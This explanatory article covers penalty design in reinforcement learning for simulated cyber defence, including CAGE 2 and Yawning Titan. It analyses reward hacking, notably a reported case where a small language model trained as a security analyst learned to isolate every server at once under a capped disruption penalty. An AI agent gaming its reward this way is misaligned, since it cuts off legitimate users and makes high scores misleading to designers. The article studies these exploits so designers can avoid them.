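# Penalty design and reward exploits in reinforcement learning for cyber defence

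## How does a defence agent learn in a simulated network?

Autonomous cyber defence uses software to watch a computer network, recognise attacks and respond without waiting for a human operator. Much of the research relies on reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an *agent*, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards actions that score higher. A *defence agent* ("blue agent" in the literature) protects a network, nearly always a simulated one, against an *attacker* ("red agent"), which may be a fixed script or a second learning program.

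If the agent disconnects an infected laptop, it stops the intruder but also interrupts whoever was using the laptop. Designers therefore subtract points for disruptive actions. The form of this *disruption penalty* can determine whether the highest-scoring agent defends the network sensibly or disconnects all of it.

### One short episode

The *state* is the full condition of the network, including which hosts (the computers on it) the attacker controls, with what level of access, and which services are running. The agent sees only an *observation*, a partial and sometimes mistaken summary of the state, like those monitoring tools produce. It then picks an *action*, and the simulator returns a *reward*, a single number that can be negative. An *episode* is a run from the starting state to a stopping point, and the *return* is the sum of its rewards. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing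 actions based on observations.

The episode below is invented, but it follows the rules of CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition environment. The attacker starts with full control of one office computer and tries to reach a server that keeps a factory running. It moves first in each turn.

| Turn | Attacker | Defence agent | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scans for other office computers | Monitors the network | 0 |
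| 2 | Lists the services on a second computer | Monitors the network | 0 |
| 3 | Exploits a service and gains ordinary user access | Analyses the wrong computer | 0 |
| 4 | Escalates to administrator access | Tries to remove the intruder and fails | −0.1 |
| 5 | Scans towards the servers | Restores the computer to a clean copy | −1 |

The return is −1.1. Removing the intruder on turn 3, and again if it came back, would have kept the return at 0, because removal carries no penalty and works as long as the attacker has only ordinary access. On turn 5, doing nothing would have brought a penalty of 0.1, against 1 for the restore, so an agent trained to maximise only the next reward would have left the intruder in place. The attacker could then have continued to the factory server, where each turn of disruption brings a penalty of 10. For this reason, agents are trained to maximise the return.

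In practice most algorithms discount later rewards slightly. The quantity they maximise from turn *t* onwards is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026), in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, set γ at 0.99, which gives a penalty 100 turns away about 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

A new agent acts more or less at random. Its policy, usually a neural network, assigns a probability to each available action based on the agent's observation. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward the agent could have expected from that situation, and raises the probability of the actions that did better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms in this field, also limits how much the policy can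 change in one update, so that a few lucky episodes do not erase what the agent learned earlier. The agent is given no examples of good defence, so the designer has to express every goal through the reward.

### Why the network is simulated

A defence agent learns from its mistakes, so it needs somewhere safe to practise. In *Beyond CAGE*, Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues at Apple (2022) point out that live attacks on a working network can badly disrupt the business that depends on it. A copy built from virtual machines avoids this harm but is slow. They cite an experiment in which a single episode on a small virtual network took 20 to 30 minutes. At that pace, a million episodes run one after another would take between 38 and 57 years. A simulator that only keeps track of who controls what runs far faster. This speed matters because agents need so much practice. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis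 gave each of theirs up to 2.5 million turns.

The drawback of training in a simulator is that it differs from a real network. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 25 practitioners from universities, industry and government. It warns that an agent can learn from artefacts of a crude simulator, and then perform very well there but unpredictably on a real network.

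They consider *simulated users* ("green agents"), programs that generate legitimate activity, equally important. Without them, an agent may learn a defence that stops the attacker but would disrupt normal traffic on a real network, because the simulator has no normal traffic to disrupt. Simulated users also make detection harder, because some innocent activity looks suspicious. Cutting off a machine that had no part in the attack is a *false positive*.

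A defence agent usually chooses from a few actions. *Monitor* checks the whole network for signs of trouble, and *analyse* examines one host closely. *Remove* ends the intruder's processes, but only if the intruder has not gained administrator access. *Restore* resets a host to a clean copy, which works against any level of access but interrupts the host's legitimate user. *Decoy* sets up a fake service that traps an attacker who tries to exploit it. *Isolate* disconnects a host from the network and is the simplest form of *containment*, which covers any action that cuts off a suspected threat, such as blocking a domain or resetting an account.

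### CAGE Challenge 2

DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, released CAGE (Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation) Challenge 2 on 1 April 2022. The challenge runs on a simulator called CybORG. The organisers scored competitors' defence agents over episodes of 30, 50 and 100 turns. The environment has since become a standard benchmark.

Its network has 13 hosts in three subnets. The first subnet holds five office computers, and the attacker begins on one of them. The second holds three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine. The third, which the attacker can reach only through the second, holds three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. The agent observes 52 bits, four for each host, which record signs of scanning or exploitation and the attacker's apparent level of access.

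The agent faces three scripted attackers. "B-line" uses prior knowledge of the layout to take the shortest route to the operational server. "Meander" explores, taking over each subnet before it moves to the next. The third does nothing, which tests whether the agent can leave the network alone when there is no attack. Simulated users also raise false alarms in the background.

Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, who work at DST Group, give the reward for each turn as

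R = −0.1(H − 1) − S − B − 10I

Here H is the number of ordinary hosts, and S the number of servers, on which the attacker has administrator access. B is 1 if the agent used *restore* on that turn, and I is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. The "− 1" after H leaves out the attacker's first foothold, which the agent cannot remove. Ordinary user access carries no penalty. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (Foley and Highnam, 2024) describes the same penalties in the first CAGE challenge.

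The best possible return is therefore 0. Wolk and colleagues reproduce the organisers' baseline results. Over 100 turns against B-line, an agent that did nothing averaged −1,134, and one that acted at random averaged −727. A simple rule that used only *restore* scored −184, and a basic PPO agent scored −30. The Apple team's best entry, which came second in the competition, scored −11.5.

The idle agent lost more than 11 points a turn on average. If an attacker had administrator access to every machine but never disrupted the operational server, the agent would lose at most 4.8 points a turn, so the server must have been out of action for at least roughly two-thirds of the episode. The 10-point term outweighs all the other penalties, and a competent agent therefore concentrates on keeping the attacker away from that server.

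CAGE 2's action set and reward formula limit what it can show about disruption. The agent can choose among 145 actions (sleep, monitor, and eleven others for each of the 13 hosts), but none of them is *isolate*. Since the agent takes one action a turn, the penalty for restores can never exceed 1 point a turn. The formula has no term for the simulated users' lost work, so the flat penalty for a restore has to represent all of it.

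### Yawning Titan

Yawning Titan, a simpler simulator that the British government's defence laboratory, Dstl, released in July 2022, does include isolation. The project's own introduction, *YAWNING TITAN* (2022), describes an abstract, graph-based environment in which only the defender learns and the attacker acts according to set probabilities. The network is a set of nodes joined by lines, with no operating systems or named services. Each node has a vulnerability score, and the attacker spreads along the lines. Isolating a node deletes its lines.

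Bates and colleagues took the following rewards from the project's code repository, and describe the list as partial.

| Action or state | Reward |
|---|---|
| Isolate a node | −10 |
| Add a deceptive node | −8 |
| Restore a node | −1 |
| Make a node safe, or reduce its vulnerability | −0.5 |
| Reconnect a node | 0 |
| Scan the network | 0 |
| Do nothing | +0.5 |
| More than 30% of nodes compromised | −1 per compromised node |
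| Vulnerability reduced | +4 × the reduction |

Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023), in *Defending the unknown*, trained agents in the same simulator and report the same basic action penalties, with some conditions. They report that reconnecting a node earned 5 points if it lowered the number of isolated nodes. An agent would not benefit from repeatedly isolating and reconnecting the same node to collect this bonus, because each pair of actions loses 5 points, while two turns of doing nothing earn 1. They also describe the penalty for widespread infection as an addition to the penalties for particular actions, such as restoring a node or doing nothing, whereas Bates and colleagues list it as a penalty on the state of the network. Both accounts give the same penalty for isolating a node, which matters most here.

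Acuto and colleagues counted 100 points for a win and −100 for a loss, but both amounts default to zero in Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.game_modes.components.rewards*. The default reward function is "standard_rewards", but users can choose another or write their own, so saying that an agent was "trained in Yawning Titan" does not specify what it was trained to maximise.

### Why the rewards are negative, and what the numbers trade

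A network defence agent can never win outright, as a chess program can, because the attacker is never beaten for good. The best outcome is that nothing happens, so designers score that as zero and subtract points for anything worse. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) contrasts this with the video games that made reinforcement learning well known, where the agent collects points as it makes progress. A defence agent, somewhat like a human security team, gets feedback mostly on its failures.

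The differences between rewards matter more than whether the rewards are negative. If every episode lasts 100 turns, adding 1 to the reward on every turn raises every policy's return by 100 and leaves their ranking unchanged. In Yawning Titan, isolating a node scores 10.5 points less than doing nothing, and that difference decides the ranking. Once an episode can end early, however, adding a constant to every reward can change the ranking. Acuto and colleagues declared the attacker the winner when it held 80% of the network. In a 50-node network with 39 nodes compromised, a penalty of 1 point per compromised node takes away 39 points a turn, and losing one more node would end the episode. If defeat itself carries no penalty, as under the default setting, the agent can score higher by losing quickly than by prolonging a losing defence.

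The penalties also determine how an agent weighs harms that have little in common. In CAGE 2, a restore carries the same penalty as ten turns of attacker control over an office computer. Suppose an agent finds an intruder on an office computer with five turns left in the episode, and the intruder is too far from the servers to do further damage. Ignoring the intruder loses at most 0.5 points and restoring the computer loses 1, so the policy with the best return ignores it. Nobody running a real network would endorse that as a rule. Restoring the operational server carries the same 1-point penalty as restoring an office computer, an equivalence of the kind that Hicks and colleagues warn designers against creating by accident.

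Yawning Titan's penalty jumps at the 30% threshold. On the published list, the agent loses nothing when 15 of 50 nodes are compromised and 16 points a turn when 16 are. In their 2026 paper, Bates and colleagues call the values arbitrary and note that the simulator comes with no clear justification for them. They also question the use of *dense* rewards, which attach a number to many states and actions, as opposed to *sparse* rewards, which the agent receives in only a few kinds of state. Still, any scheme that reduces defence to one number sets relative weights of some sort, and leaving a harm out of the formula gives it a weight of zero.

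### Reward hacking

Poorly chosen rewards and penalties can lead to *reward hacking*, in which an agent scores highly on the written reward but fails to achieve its purpose. Suppose a designer who wants to keep intruders out of a network uses no penalties and gives the agent 1 point each time it removes an intruder from a host. An agent that permanently shuts the attacker out on turn 3 scores 1 point, while one that leaves a weak host open, lets the attacker in and removes it every second turn scores 50 points over a 100-turn episode. Training will favour the second agent.

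The agent has no access to what the designer meant. It can compare policies only by their return, and by that measure the second policy is fifty times better. A high average return cannot reveal the problem, because the agent has learned to inflate it. Hicks and colleagues therefore recommend measuring what happens on the network itself, such as which hosts the attacker compromises and how often.

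### Two kinds of agent

The field now has two kinds of defence agent. The first kind, used in the environments above, is a small neural network trained from scratch. Bates and colleagues' 2026 experiments used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units each, which is tiny by current standards, and the agents began with no knowledge of computers. Hicks and colleagues count this as an advantage, because attackers often exploit assumptions that people made when designing a system, and an agent that learns only from interaction need not share them. Training from scratch also makes the agent narrow. Acuto and colleagues note that an agent trained on an 18-node network will not run on a larger or smaller one, because the number of nodes determines the list of actions.

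The newer kind of agent is a large language model to which a developer has given containment tools, such as commands that isolate a host or reset an account. It has broad knowledge of computing from its training text, and it can read a description of a network it has not seen before. Some developers use such a model as it is. Others train it further with rewards for stopping attacks, and they must then decide how much to penalise the disruption it causes, as the designers of CAGE 2 and Yawning Titan did.

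## What can a containment penalty be charged for?

Before setting the size of a disruption penalty, a designer has to decide what triggers it. Suppose an agent disconnects a laptop for three hours. The designer could subtract points for disconnecting it, for every minute it stays offline, or for every email its owner fails to send. These rules can favour different policies even if they subtract the same number of points in a typical episode.

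The table lists four such choices and the penalty each one subtracts per turn. The fixed number of points is *c*, *a* is 1 if the agent isolates a host on that turn and 0 otherwise, and *n* is the number of hosts offline. For each host *i*, *xᵢ* is 1 while the host is offline and 0 otherwise, and *wᵢ* is the penalty for that host. The threshold is *k*, and *b* is the number of legitimate user requests that containment blocked on that turn.

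| Choice | One option | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The action, or the state that follows | c × a | c × n |
| From the first host, or only past a threshold | c × n | c × n if n > k, otherwise 0 |
| All hosts alike, or by importance | c × n | w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … |
| The isolation itself, or the activity it blocks | c × n | c × b |

A designer can combine these freely, for instance by weighting hosts by importance and also charging for every turn they spend offline.

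### Paying once or paying every turn

A penalty of *c* for the action of isolating a host totals *c* however long the isolation lasts, while a penalty of *c* for each turn the host spends in the isolated state totals *c × d* over *d* turns.

Yawning Titan deducts 10 points for the action of isolating a node. It also penalises the state of the network. Once the attacker holds more than 30% of the nodes, the agent loses 1 point per compromised node on every turn. Above that threshold, an isolation that prevents one compromise recovers its 10 points after ten turns. The agent also gives up the half point it would have earned by doing nothing, so it has a net gain on the eleventh turn. A discount factor of 0.99 delays this by about half a turn.

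Episodes last much longer than that. If an agent isolates a node on the first turn of a 100-turn episode, and this prevents the compromise of one other node that would have counted on each of the remaining 99 turns, the agent gains 88.5 points over doing nothing. In the 500-turn episodes that Acuto and colleagues used, the same move would gain 488.5.

The agent then has no reason to reconnect the node. In the reward list that Bates and colleagues reproduce, reconnecting scores half a point less than doing nothing, so it lowers the return even if the attacker poses no further threat to that node. If the threat remains, reconnecting also risks a new compromise, and isolating the node again incurs another 10-point penalty. The policy with the best return leaves the node offline until the episode ends.

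The 5-point bonus for reconnecting a node that Acuto and colleagues describe gives back half of the penalty. The bonus is the same size on turn 490 as on turn 20, so the agent has little reason to reconnect a node early. With a discount factor of 0.99, waiting one more turn reduces the bonus's discounted value by only 0.05 points and keeps the node out of the attacker's reach for that turn. An agent could therefore keep several nodes offline for almost the whole episode, then reconnect them one by one in the final turns, when a new infection has little time to do damage. The network would look healthy at the end even though users had been cut off for most of the episode.

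Yawning Titan's code also contains a separate environment that offers both kinds of penalty. In Dstl's *Source code for yawning_titan.envs.specific.nsa_node_def*, a game lasts 1,000 turns, by default on an 18-node network. The agent earns 500 points for surviving to the end and loses 500 if the attacker takes every node. One reward setting subtracts 10 points whenever the agent isolates or reconnects a node. A separate switch subtracts 0.5 points per isolated node on every turn. The code's documentation, Dstl's *yawning titan.envs.specific.nsa node def*, attributes the 10-point figure to a paper on the US National Security Agency's website.

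The two rules give opposite advice about how long an isolation should last:

| Time one node spends offline | Total at 10 points per change | Total at 0.5 points per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 5 turns, then reconnected | 20 | 2.5 |
| 40 turns, then reconnected | 20 | 20 |
| All 1,000 turns | 10 | 500 |

Under the 10-point rule, permanent isolation incurs a smaller penalty than temporary isolation, because the agent avoids the penalty for reconnecting. This is backwards, because reconnecting ends the disruption. Under the half-point rule, the agent avoids half a point of penalty for each turn it cuts from an isolation. It will tend to reconnect the node when the expected harm from doing so falls below half a point a turn.

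However, a penalty on the state adds up quickly. Keeping one node offline for the whole game subtracts 500 points, equal to the reward for winning. The environment also has a minimal reward setting that gives 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. With the half-point switch also on, isolating one node for four turns cancels the difference between winning and losing. Both penalties are off by default, so an agent trained on the default settings incurs neither.

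A one-off penalty makes more sense for an action whose harm is brief, such as *restore* in CAGE 2, which makes a machine unavailable to its user only while it resets. The points saved by restoring a machine offset the 1-point penalty after ten turns on an ordinary host and after one turn on a server, provided the restore keeps the attacker out that long. If the attacker retakes an ordinary host every five turns, each restore saves only half a point.

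These sums leave out the chance that the attacker spreads. Suppose *d* turns remain, and an attacker left alone on an office computer has a probability *p* of disrupting the operational server once before the end. A defender that ignores the attacker then loses an average of 0.1*d* + 10*p* points. With five turns left, restoring the computer is better when *p* exceeds 5%.

### Free compromises below a threshold

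Designers can exempt small amounts of harm in two ways. The formula in the table subtracts nothing up to the threshold and then charges for every host, including those below it. A gentler version, *c × (n − k)*, charges only for the excess. Yawning Titan uses the abrupt version for compromised nodes, which makes the value of protecting a node depend heavily on how many the attacker already holds. In a 50-node network, where the threshold falls at 15 nodes, the sums are:

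| Nodes the attacker holds | Saved per turn by preventing the next compromise | Time for a 10-point isolation to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 0 | Never |
| 15 | 16 | Less than one turn |
| 16 or more | 1 | Ten turns |

The ten-turn break-even therefore holds only in a network that is already badly compromised. Earlier in an attack, isolation saves nothing directly, though it may delay the attacker from crossing the threshold.

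Doing nothing earns half a point a turn. Suppose the attacker stalls after taking 15 of the 50 nodes. An agent that did nothing for 100 turns would finish with 50 points and 30% of its network compromised. An agent that kept every node clean by restoring one on every turn would finish with −100, ignoring any reward for reducing vulnerability. A real attacker would not stall there, so training will probably produce a policy that idles while the infection spreads and starts to contain it as it approaches the sixteenth node. The extra penalty that Acuto and colleagues describe for idling during a widespread infection would not encourage an early response.

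Bates and colleagues dropped the threshold from the version of these rewards that they used in their own experiments. The agent lost 1 point for each compromised node, starting with the first, and 0.5 for a restore. Doing nothing lost it 0.1 instead of earning 0.5. Restoring a compromised node therefore avoids a larger penalty than it incurs within one turn. However, a penalty on the state still depends on when the simulator reads the state. Bates and colleagues point out that the attacker can take a node and the agent can clean it within the same turn, in which case the agent is not penalised for the compromise.

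A threshold can also apply to defensive measures. Acuto and colleagues subtracted the usual 8 points for each deceptive node and 5 more for any beyond the third. A designer could give isolation a similar allowance, reasoning that an organisation can do without a machine or two. If the first two isolations carried no penalty, the agent would use both whenever they hindered the attacker at all, and it would choose the two hosts whose isolation hindered the attacker most. That would be fine for spare laptops, but if one of the hosts ran the payroll, the designer would need some way to give the agent that information.

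### Weighting hosts by importance

The obvious way to set a containment penalty is to make it larger for important hosts. A version of CAGE 2 that adds isolation does this, though some researchers still use the original actions, as in *Ask the Expert* (2026).

*Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Tholl, Rivest and colleagues, 2025) added three actions that human operators have: *isolate*, *unisolate* and *patch*. The attacker's attempts to exploit a service, gain administrator access or disrupt the operational server fail if they come from an isolated host or target one. But the attacker stays on the isolated host and can resume the attack when the agent reconnects it, unless the agent has also used *remove* or *restore*.

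Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the chance that an exploit against it fails. The score starts at 0, rises by 0.3 with each patch and falls by 0.35 with each attack, so an agent that patches a host every turn cannot keep up with an attacker that targets it every turn. Tholl and colleagues also removed the decoy actions, because they think decoys belong in a dedicated environment set up in advance. They removed *monitor* because the simulator runs it automatically after each turn.

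The penalty for isolation is 0.2 points for an office computer, 0.4 for a host in the enterprise subnet and 0.5 for one in the operational subnet. The paper does not specify whether the penalty applies once or on every turn the host stays offline. Episodes lasted 32 turns, so the penalty for keeping an office computer offline throughout would total 0.2 points if applied once and 6.4 if applied every turn. For an operational host, the totals would be 0.5 and 16.

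The weights rank the hosts sensibly, but they are badly out of proportion to the harm an attacker can do. Tholl and colleagues do not mention changing CAGE 2's 10-point penalty for each turn that the attacker disrupts the operational server. If the agent disconnects the server, it loses at most 0.5 points a turn. The factory is without its server in both cases, but the penalty is at least twenty times larger when the attacker causes the outage. An agent that cannot reliably keep the attacker out would therefore benefit from disconnecting the server first.

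Tholl and colleagues also rescaled the reward. If *r* is the simulator's reward for a turn, the agent receives

r′ = 5 × (r + 13.1) / 13.1 − 2.5

The number 13.1 is the largest single-turn loss the researchers recorded while an agent acted at random for 100,000 turns. A turn with no penalties now scores 2.5, and a turn with that loss scores −2.5. The researchers wanted rewards that separated good actions from bad ones more clearly than zeros and negative numbers do. They also planned to train agents with guidance from a teacher, and feared that constant negative rewards would push an agent away from its teacher's advice early on. The formula multiplies every reward by about 0.38, which reduces the penalty for an isolation from 0.2 points to 0.08, and then adds a constant. In episodes of fixed length, this may affect how quickly an agent learns, but not which policy scores best.

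Tholl and colleagues compared PPO with a deep Q-network (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the return from each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. They tried 162 combinations of settings for PPO and 486 for DQN, trained each combination five times for 150 episodes, and averaged the reward over the last ten episodes. The best PPO agent scored −48.5 and the best DQN agent −107.7. They do not state which scale these scores use, but it is almost certainly the original one, because even 32 turns at −2.5 on the new scale would total −80, which is less negative than the DQN score.

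The paper gives no figures for how often either agent isolated, reconnected or patched a host. In a separate comparison, PPO agents scored about the same in the original and modified environments, and Tholl and colleagues conclude that agents can still learn efficiently with the new actions available. That is a fair conclusion about training, but an agent could get such a score by isolating the right hosts, by cutting off the factory's server or by never using *isolate*.

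The agents may not have learned to use isolation well. If the rules allow an agent to isolate the computer on which the attacker starts, doing so on the first turn should strand the attacker there, for a total penalty of between 0.2 and 6.4 points. The best average score was far worse than that. Each run lasted only 4,800 turns, whereas Bates and colleagues used 2.5 million for their largest networks, and Tholl and colleagues acknowledge that training may have stopped too early.

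### Counting the work that isolation blocks

Fixed weights also don't reflect what a host is doing at the time. The penalty for isolating an office computer is 0.2 points whether its owner is working to a deadline or on holiday. A designer can instead base the penalty on the activity that isolation blocks, if the environment simulates users whose requests can fail.

Suppose simulated users send 20 requests a turn to a file server and one to a laptop, and the agent loses 0.05 points for each blocked request. The agent then loses 1 point a turn for isolating the server and 0.05 for isolating the laptop. It can learn to avoid isolating the server even though the designer never ranked the two machines, and it can learn to delay disruptive work until a quiet period.

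A penalty for failed legitimate requests has its own weak points. A backup server may receive almost no requests until the day everyone needs it, so the agent could isolate it with almost no penalty. The designer may still need to give some requests more weight than others. If simulated users give up after one failed attempt, the penalty shrinks while the outage continues. The agent also loses points for blocking the attacker's traffic if the simulator counts that traffic as legitimate requests.

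A reward function can use only what the simulator tracks, so without simulated users the designer cannot penalise an agent for lost work. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) lists Yawning Titan among the low-fidelity simulators. If an agent there isolates every node, the attacker cannot spread, and the simulation has no users whose work is interrupted. A network with no connections is the safest possible when judged only by compromised nodes, and the disruption affects the reward only through a penalty the designer sets by hand.

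Designers have set very different penalties for isolation relative to restoring a machine. In Yawning Titan's published list, the penalty for isolating a node is ten times the penalty for restoring one. In the 1,000-turn environment, it is twice the penalty for patching, the closest equivalent to restoring there. In Tholl and colleagues' version of CAGE 2, the penalty for isolating a host is between a fifth and a half of the penalty for restoring one, if the agent is penalised only once. Some of this variation might reflect differences between the networks the designers had in mind. But running the simulations can't settle which ratio is right, because none of them measures how much work an isolation prevents.

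Adding simulated users makes it possible to count the work lost to containment, but the count affects training only if the reward includes it. The CAGE 2 reward does not, so the agent receives the same penalty for restoring a busy computer as for restoring an idle one.

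## Why does a capped penalty make isolating everything the best policy?

Suppose a designer penalises the agent on every turn for each host it keeps offline. In a large network this penalty can dwarf the rest of the reward, so the designer caps the total penalty per turn. Once the agent has reached the cap, isolating another host adds nothing to the penalty.

### Where isolation becomes free

As before, *c* is the penalty per isolated host per turn and *n* the number of hosts offline. Let *K* be the cap. On each turn the agent loses *cn* or *K*, whichever is smaller. In a network of *N* hosts and an episode of *T* turns, isolating everything from start to finish loses

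min(cN, K) × T

Once *cN* exceeds *K*, the agent loses a total of *KT* however many more hosts it disconnects. Without the cap, the total would be *cNT*, which grows with the network.

The penalty reaches its cap at *K/c* isolated hosts, which is 1.5 hosts if *c* is 0.1 and *K* is 0.15. The first isolation adds 0.1 points a turn to the penalty, the second adds 0.05 and every later one adds nothing. Each later isolation still leaves the attacker one fewer host to work from. An isolation that has some chance of helping and adds no penalty always raises the expected return, so the best policy is to isolate every host.

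The cap also affects an agent that starts by isolating hosts only on good evidence. Once it has isolated two hosts in a ten-host network, it can disconnect the other eight with no further penalty. It then has little reason to reconnect them, since its penalty would not fall until nine of the ten were back online.

### An example with ten hosts

In an example network of ten hosts, each episode lasts 70 turns. The attacker enters through one host, chosen at random each time. The agent loses 0.1 points per isolated host per turn, and 40 points if the attack succeeds.

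An agent that does nothing loses 40 points. A more careful agent watches for 10 turns, then isolates the most suspicious host for the remaining 60. If this stops the attack 80% of the time, the agent loses 6 points for the isolation and an average of 8 for the attacks that get through, 14 in all. An agent that isolates all ten hosts on the first turn stops every attack, but without a cap it loses 1 point a turn, or 70 in total, so the careful policy scores best.

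A cap of 0.15 reduces the 70 points to 10.5, and isolating everything becomes the best of the three.

| Cap per turn | Isolate everything | Watch, then isolate one host | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.15 | 10.5 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 14 | 14 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 14 | 40 |
| None | 70 | 14 | 40 |

Isolating everything beats the selective policy once the cap falls below 0.2, the penalty for two isolated hosts. In general, this happens when the cap *K* is less than *L/T*, where *L* is the selective policy's average loss. To choose a safe cap, the designer therefore needs to know how well a good defence agent would perform, but designers usually train an agent to find that out.

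The cap also narrows the range of attack penalties that make careful defence worthwhile. Without a cap, watching and isolating one host is the best of the three policies when the penalty for a successful attack is between 7.5 and 320 points. A cap of 0.15 shrinks that range to between 7.5 and 22.5 points.

The best policy isolates all ten hosts, rather than only some of them, because the capped penalty stops growing after the second. Suppose the agent picks some hosts at random on the first turn and isolates them for the whole episode. Each has a one in ten chance of being the attacker's entry point, so isolating it saves an average of 4 points. Without a cap, each isolation also adds 7 points of penalty, so the agent is better off isolating none. With a cap of 0.15, the first host adds 7 points, the second 3.5 and the rest nothing. The average loss is 43 with one host isolated, 42.5 with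 two and 38.5 with three, and it then falls by 4 with each further host. With nine it is 14.5, still slightly worse than watching, and with all ten it is 10.5, which is better.

The agent could improve on this a little by waiting before it disconnects everything. Each turn of delay saves 0.15 points, but waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of losing the episode during that turn is below 0.375%. If attacks can move quickly, the best time to disconnect everything is the first turn.

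The careful agent described so far is skilled, but an agent at the start of training is not. A beginner that watches for 10 turns and then isolates a host at random stops the attack 10% of the time and loses 42 points on average, more than if it had done nothing. Isolating everything requires no skill and loses 35 points at a cap of 0.5. The careful policy is the best available at that cap, losing 14 points, but anything the beginner can do selectively loses more than 35. Training may well reach mass isolation first and then have trouble leaving it. In this example, isolating everything does worse than doing nothing only if the cap exceeds about 0.57.

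### Cybersec OpenEnv

The only documented case of this exploit comes from *Teaching a 1.5B LLM to be a SOC Analyst*, by a developer who writes under the pen name Lonely Guy (2026). The paper describes Cybersec OpenEnv, an environment in which a small language model does the work of an analyst in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's network for attacks. The environment is named after OpenEnv, a framework for building and running isolated environments for training agents by reinforcement learning.

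The environment has four scenarios, each a chain of stages the attacker has to complete. Lonely Guy used three for training and kept the fourth to test whether the agent could handle an attack it had never seen.

| Scenario | What the attacker does | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Steals an access token from the system that builds the company's software, plants a tampered component, reaches the payments system and copies the data warehouse | 70 |
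| Identity takeover | Sends a targeted phishing email, wears the victim down with login approval requests, goes through the helpdesk to the personnel portal and copies cloud data | 70 |
| Insider | Searches code repositories for passwords and keys, then moves through test systems to the live ones and copies a database | 80 |
| Cloud metadata (test only) | Tricks a server into revealing cloud credentials, uses them to gain further access, copies encryption keys and takes stored files | 70 |

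The attacker is a script with a stealthy, aggressive or opportunistic style. The style determines how long it stays at each stage, how visible it is and how readily it tries another route when the agent blocks one. The agent sees late alerts with unreliable severity scores, the results of its earlier investigations, a list of valid targets and a record of what it has already contained.

On each turn the agent chooses one of six actions: monitor, investigate a target, isolate an asset (a server or similar resource), revoke an identity, block outgoing traffic or patch. It writes its choice in a fixed format, and an invalid answer uses up the turn and incurs a penalty.

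The defence agent was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Lonely Guy chose it partly so that several full training runs would fit on ordinary hardware, and the training used a single GPU of the kind available through Google Colab. A small model can also run inside a company's own network, so records of the company's systems and staff never have to leave it.

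Early training produced a high average return, which initially pleased the developer. But the standard deviation of the returns across the generated batches was exactly 0.0, so every episode had the same return.

The model had learned to isolate every server in the company on the first turn, before the attacker had moved. Lonely Guy traced this to the disruption penalty, which had a hard cap per turn. The fix was to remove the cap, so that the penalty grew in proportion to the number of isolated assets. The model soon found another shortcut, which involved isolating only one asset.

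The account fits the arithmetic well but omits the value of the cap and the penalty per asset, so a reader cannot work out how far below the switching point the cap lay. It also does not explain how an agent that takes one action per turn could isolate every server on the first turn. Perhaps one action could name several targets, or perhaps "Tick 0" is shorthand for the opening turns. The return is almost the same either way. In the ten-host example with the 0.15 cap, an agent that isolated one host per turn until none were left would lose 10.45 points if the attacker did not win in the meantime, compared with 10.5 for isolating them all on the first turn.

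Lonely Guy also calls mass isolation the "globally optimal play", which is harder to accept. If the one-asset shortcut was already available under the cap, it should have scored at least as well, since isolating one asset never carries a larger penalty than isolating all of them. Mass isolation could have tied with the shortcut, or it could have been a very good policy that training happened to reach first.

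The post is one developer's account of one project. It compares the final agent with an untrained model and with simple scripted policies, but not with an agent trained under the capped penalty, and the developer changed several other things along with the cap. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that varies only the cap, though one would not be difficult to run. Based on the ten-host example, the number of hosts a fully trained agent isolates should drop abruptly when the cap rises past a value the designer can calculate in advance. Until someone tests this, the case for the effect rests mainly on the arithmetic, with the post as an illustration.

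### Why training stays in the exploit

Lonely Guy trained the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models. GRPO runs the model several times on the same situation and compares each result with the group's average, whereas PPO trains a second neural network to estimate the expected result.

The score that results from this comparison is the attempt's *advantage*. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, write it as

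Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

where rᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a group consists of six attempts at the ten-host example. In one, the agent isolates all ten hosts. In the other five, it watches first, and it isolates the right host in four of them. The table shows how the 0.15 cap changes the comparison.

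| Attempt | Return without cap | Advantage without cap | Return with cap | Advantage with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate everything (1) | −70 | −1.83 | −10.5 | +0.20 |
| Watch, right host (4) | −6 | +0.68 | −6 | +0.51 |
| Watch, wrong host (1) | −46 | −0.89 | −46 | −2.22 |

Training strongly discourages mass isolation when the penalty is uncapped. The cap gives mass isolation a positive advantage, while the five careful attempts average −0.04, so the agent becomes slightly more likely to isolate everything the next time.

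If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group's average and every advantage is zero, which He and colleagues call "advantage collapse". Each attempt contributes to the model's update in proportion to its advantage, so the update is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *ExTra* (2026) gives the proof and notes one exception. Some developers add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and this penalty still acts when the rewards are equal. It might slowly restore some variety, but it carries no information about defending a network.

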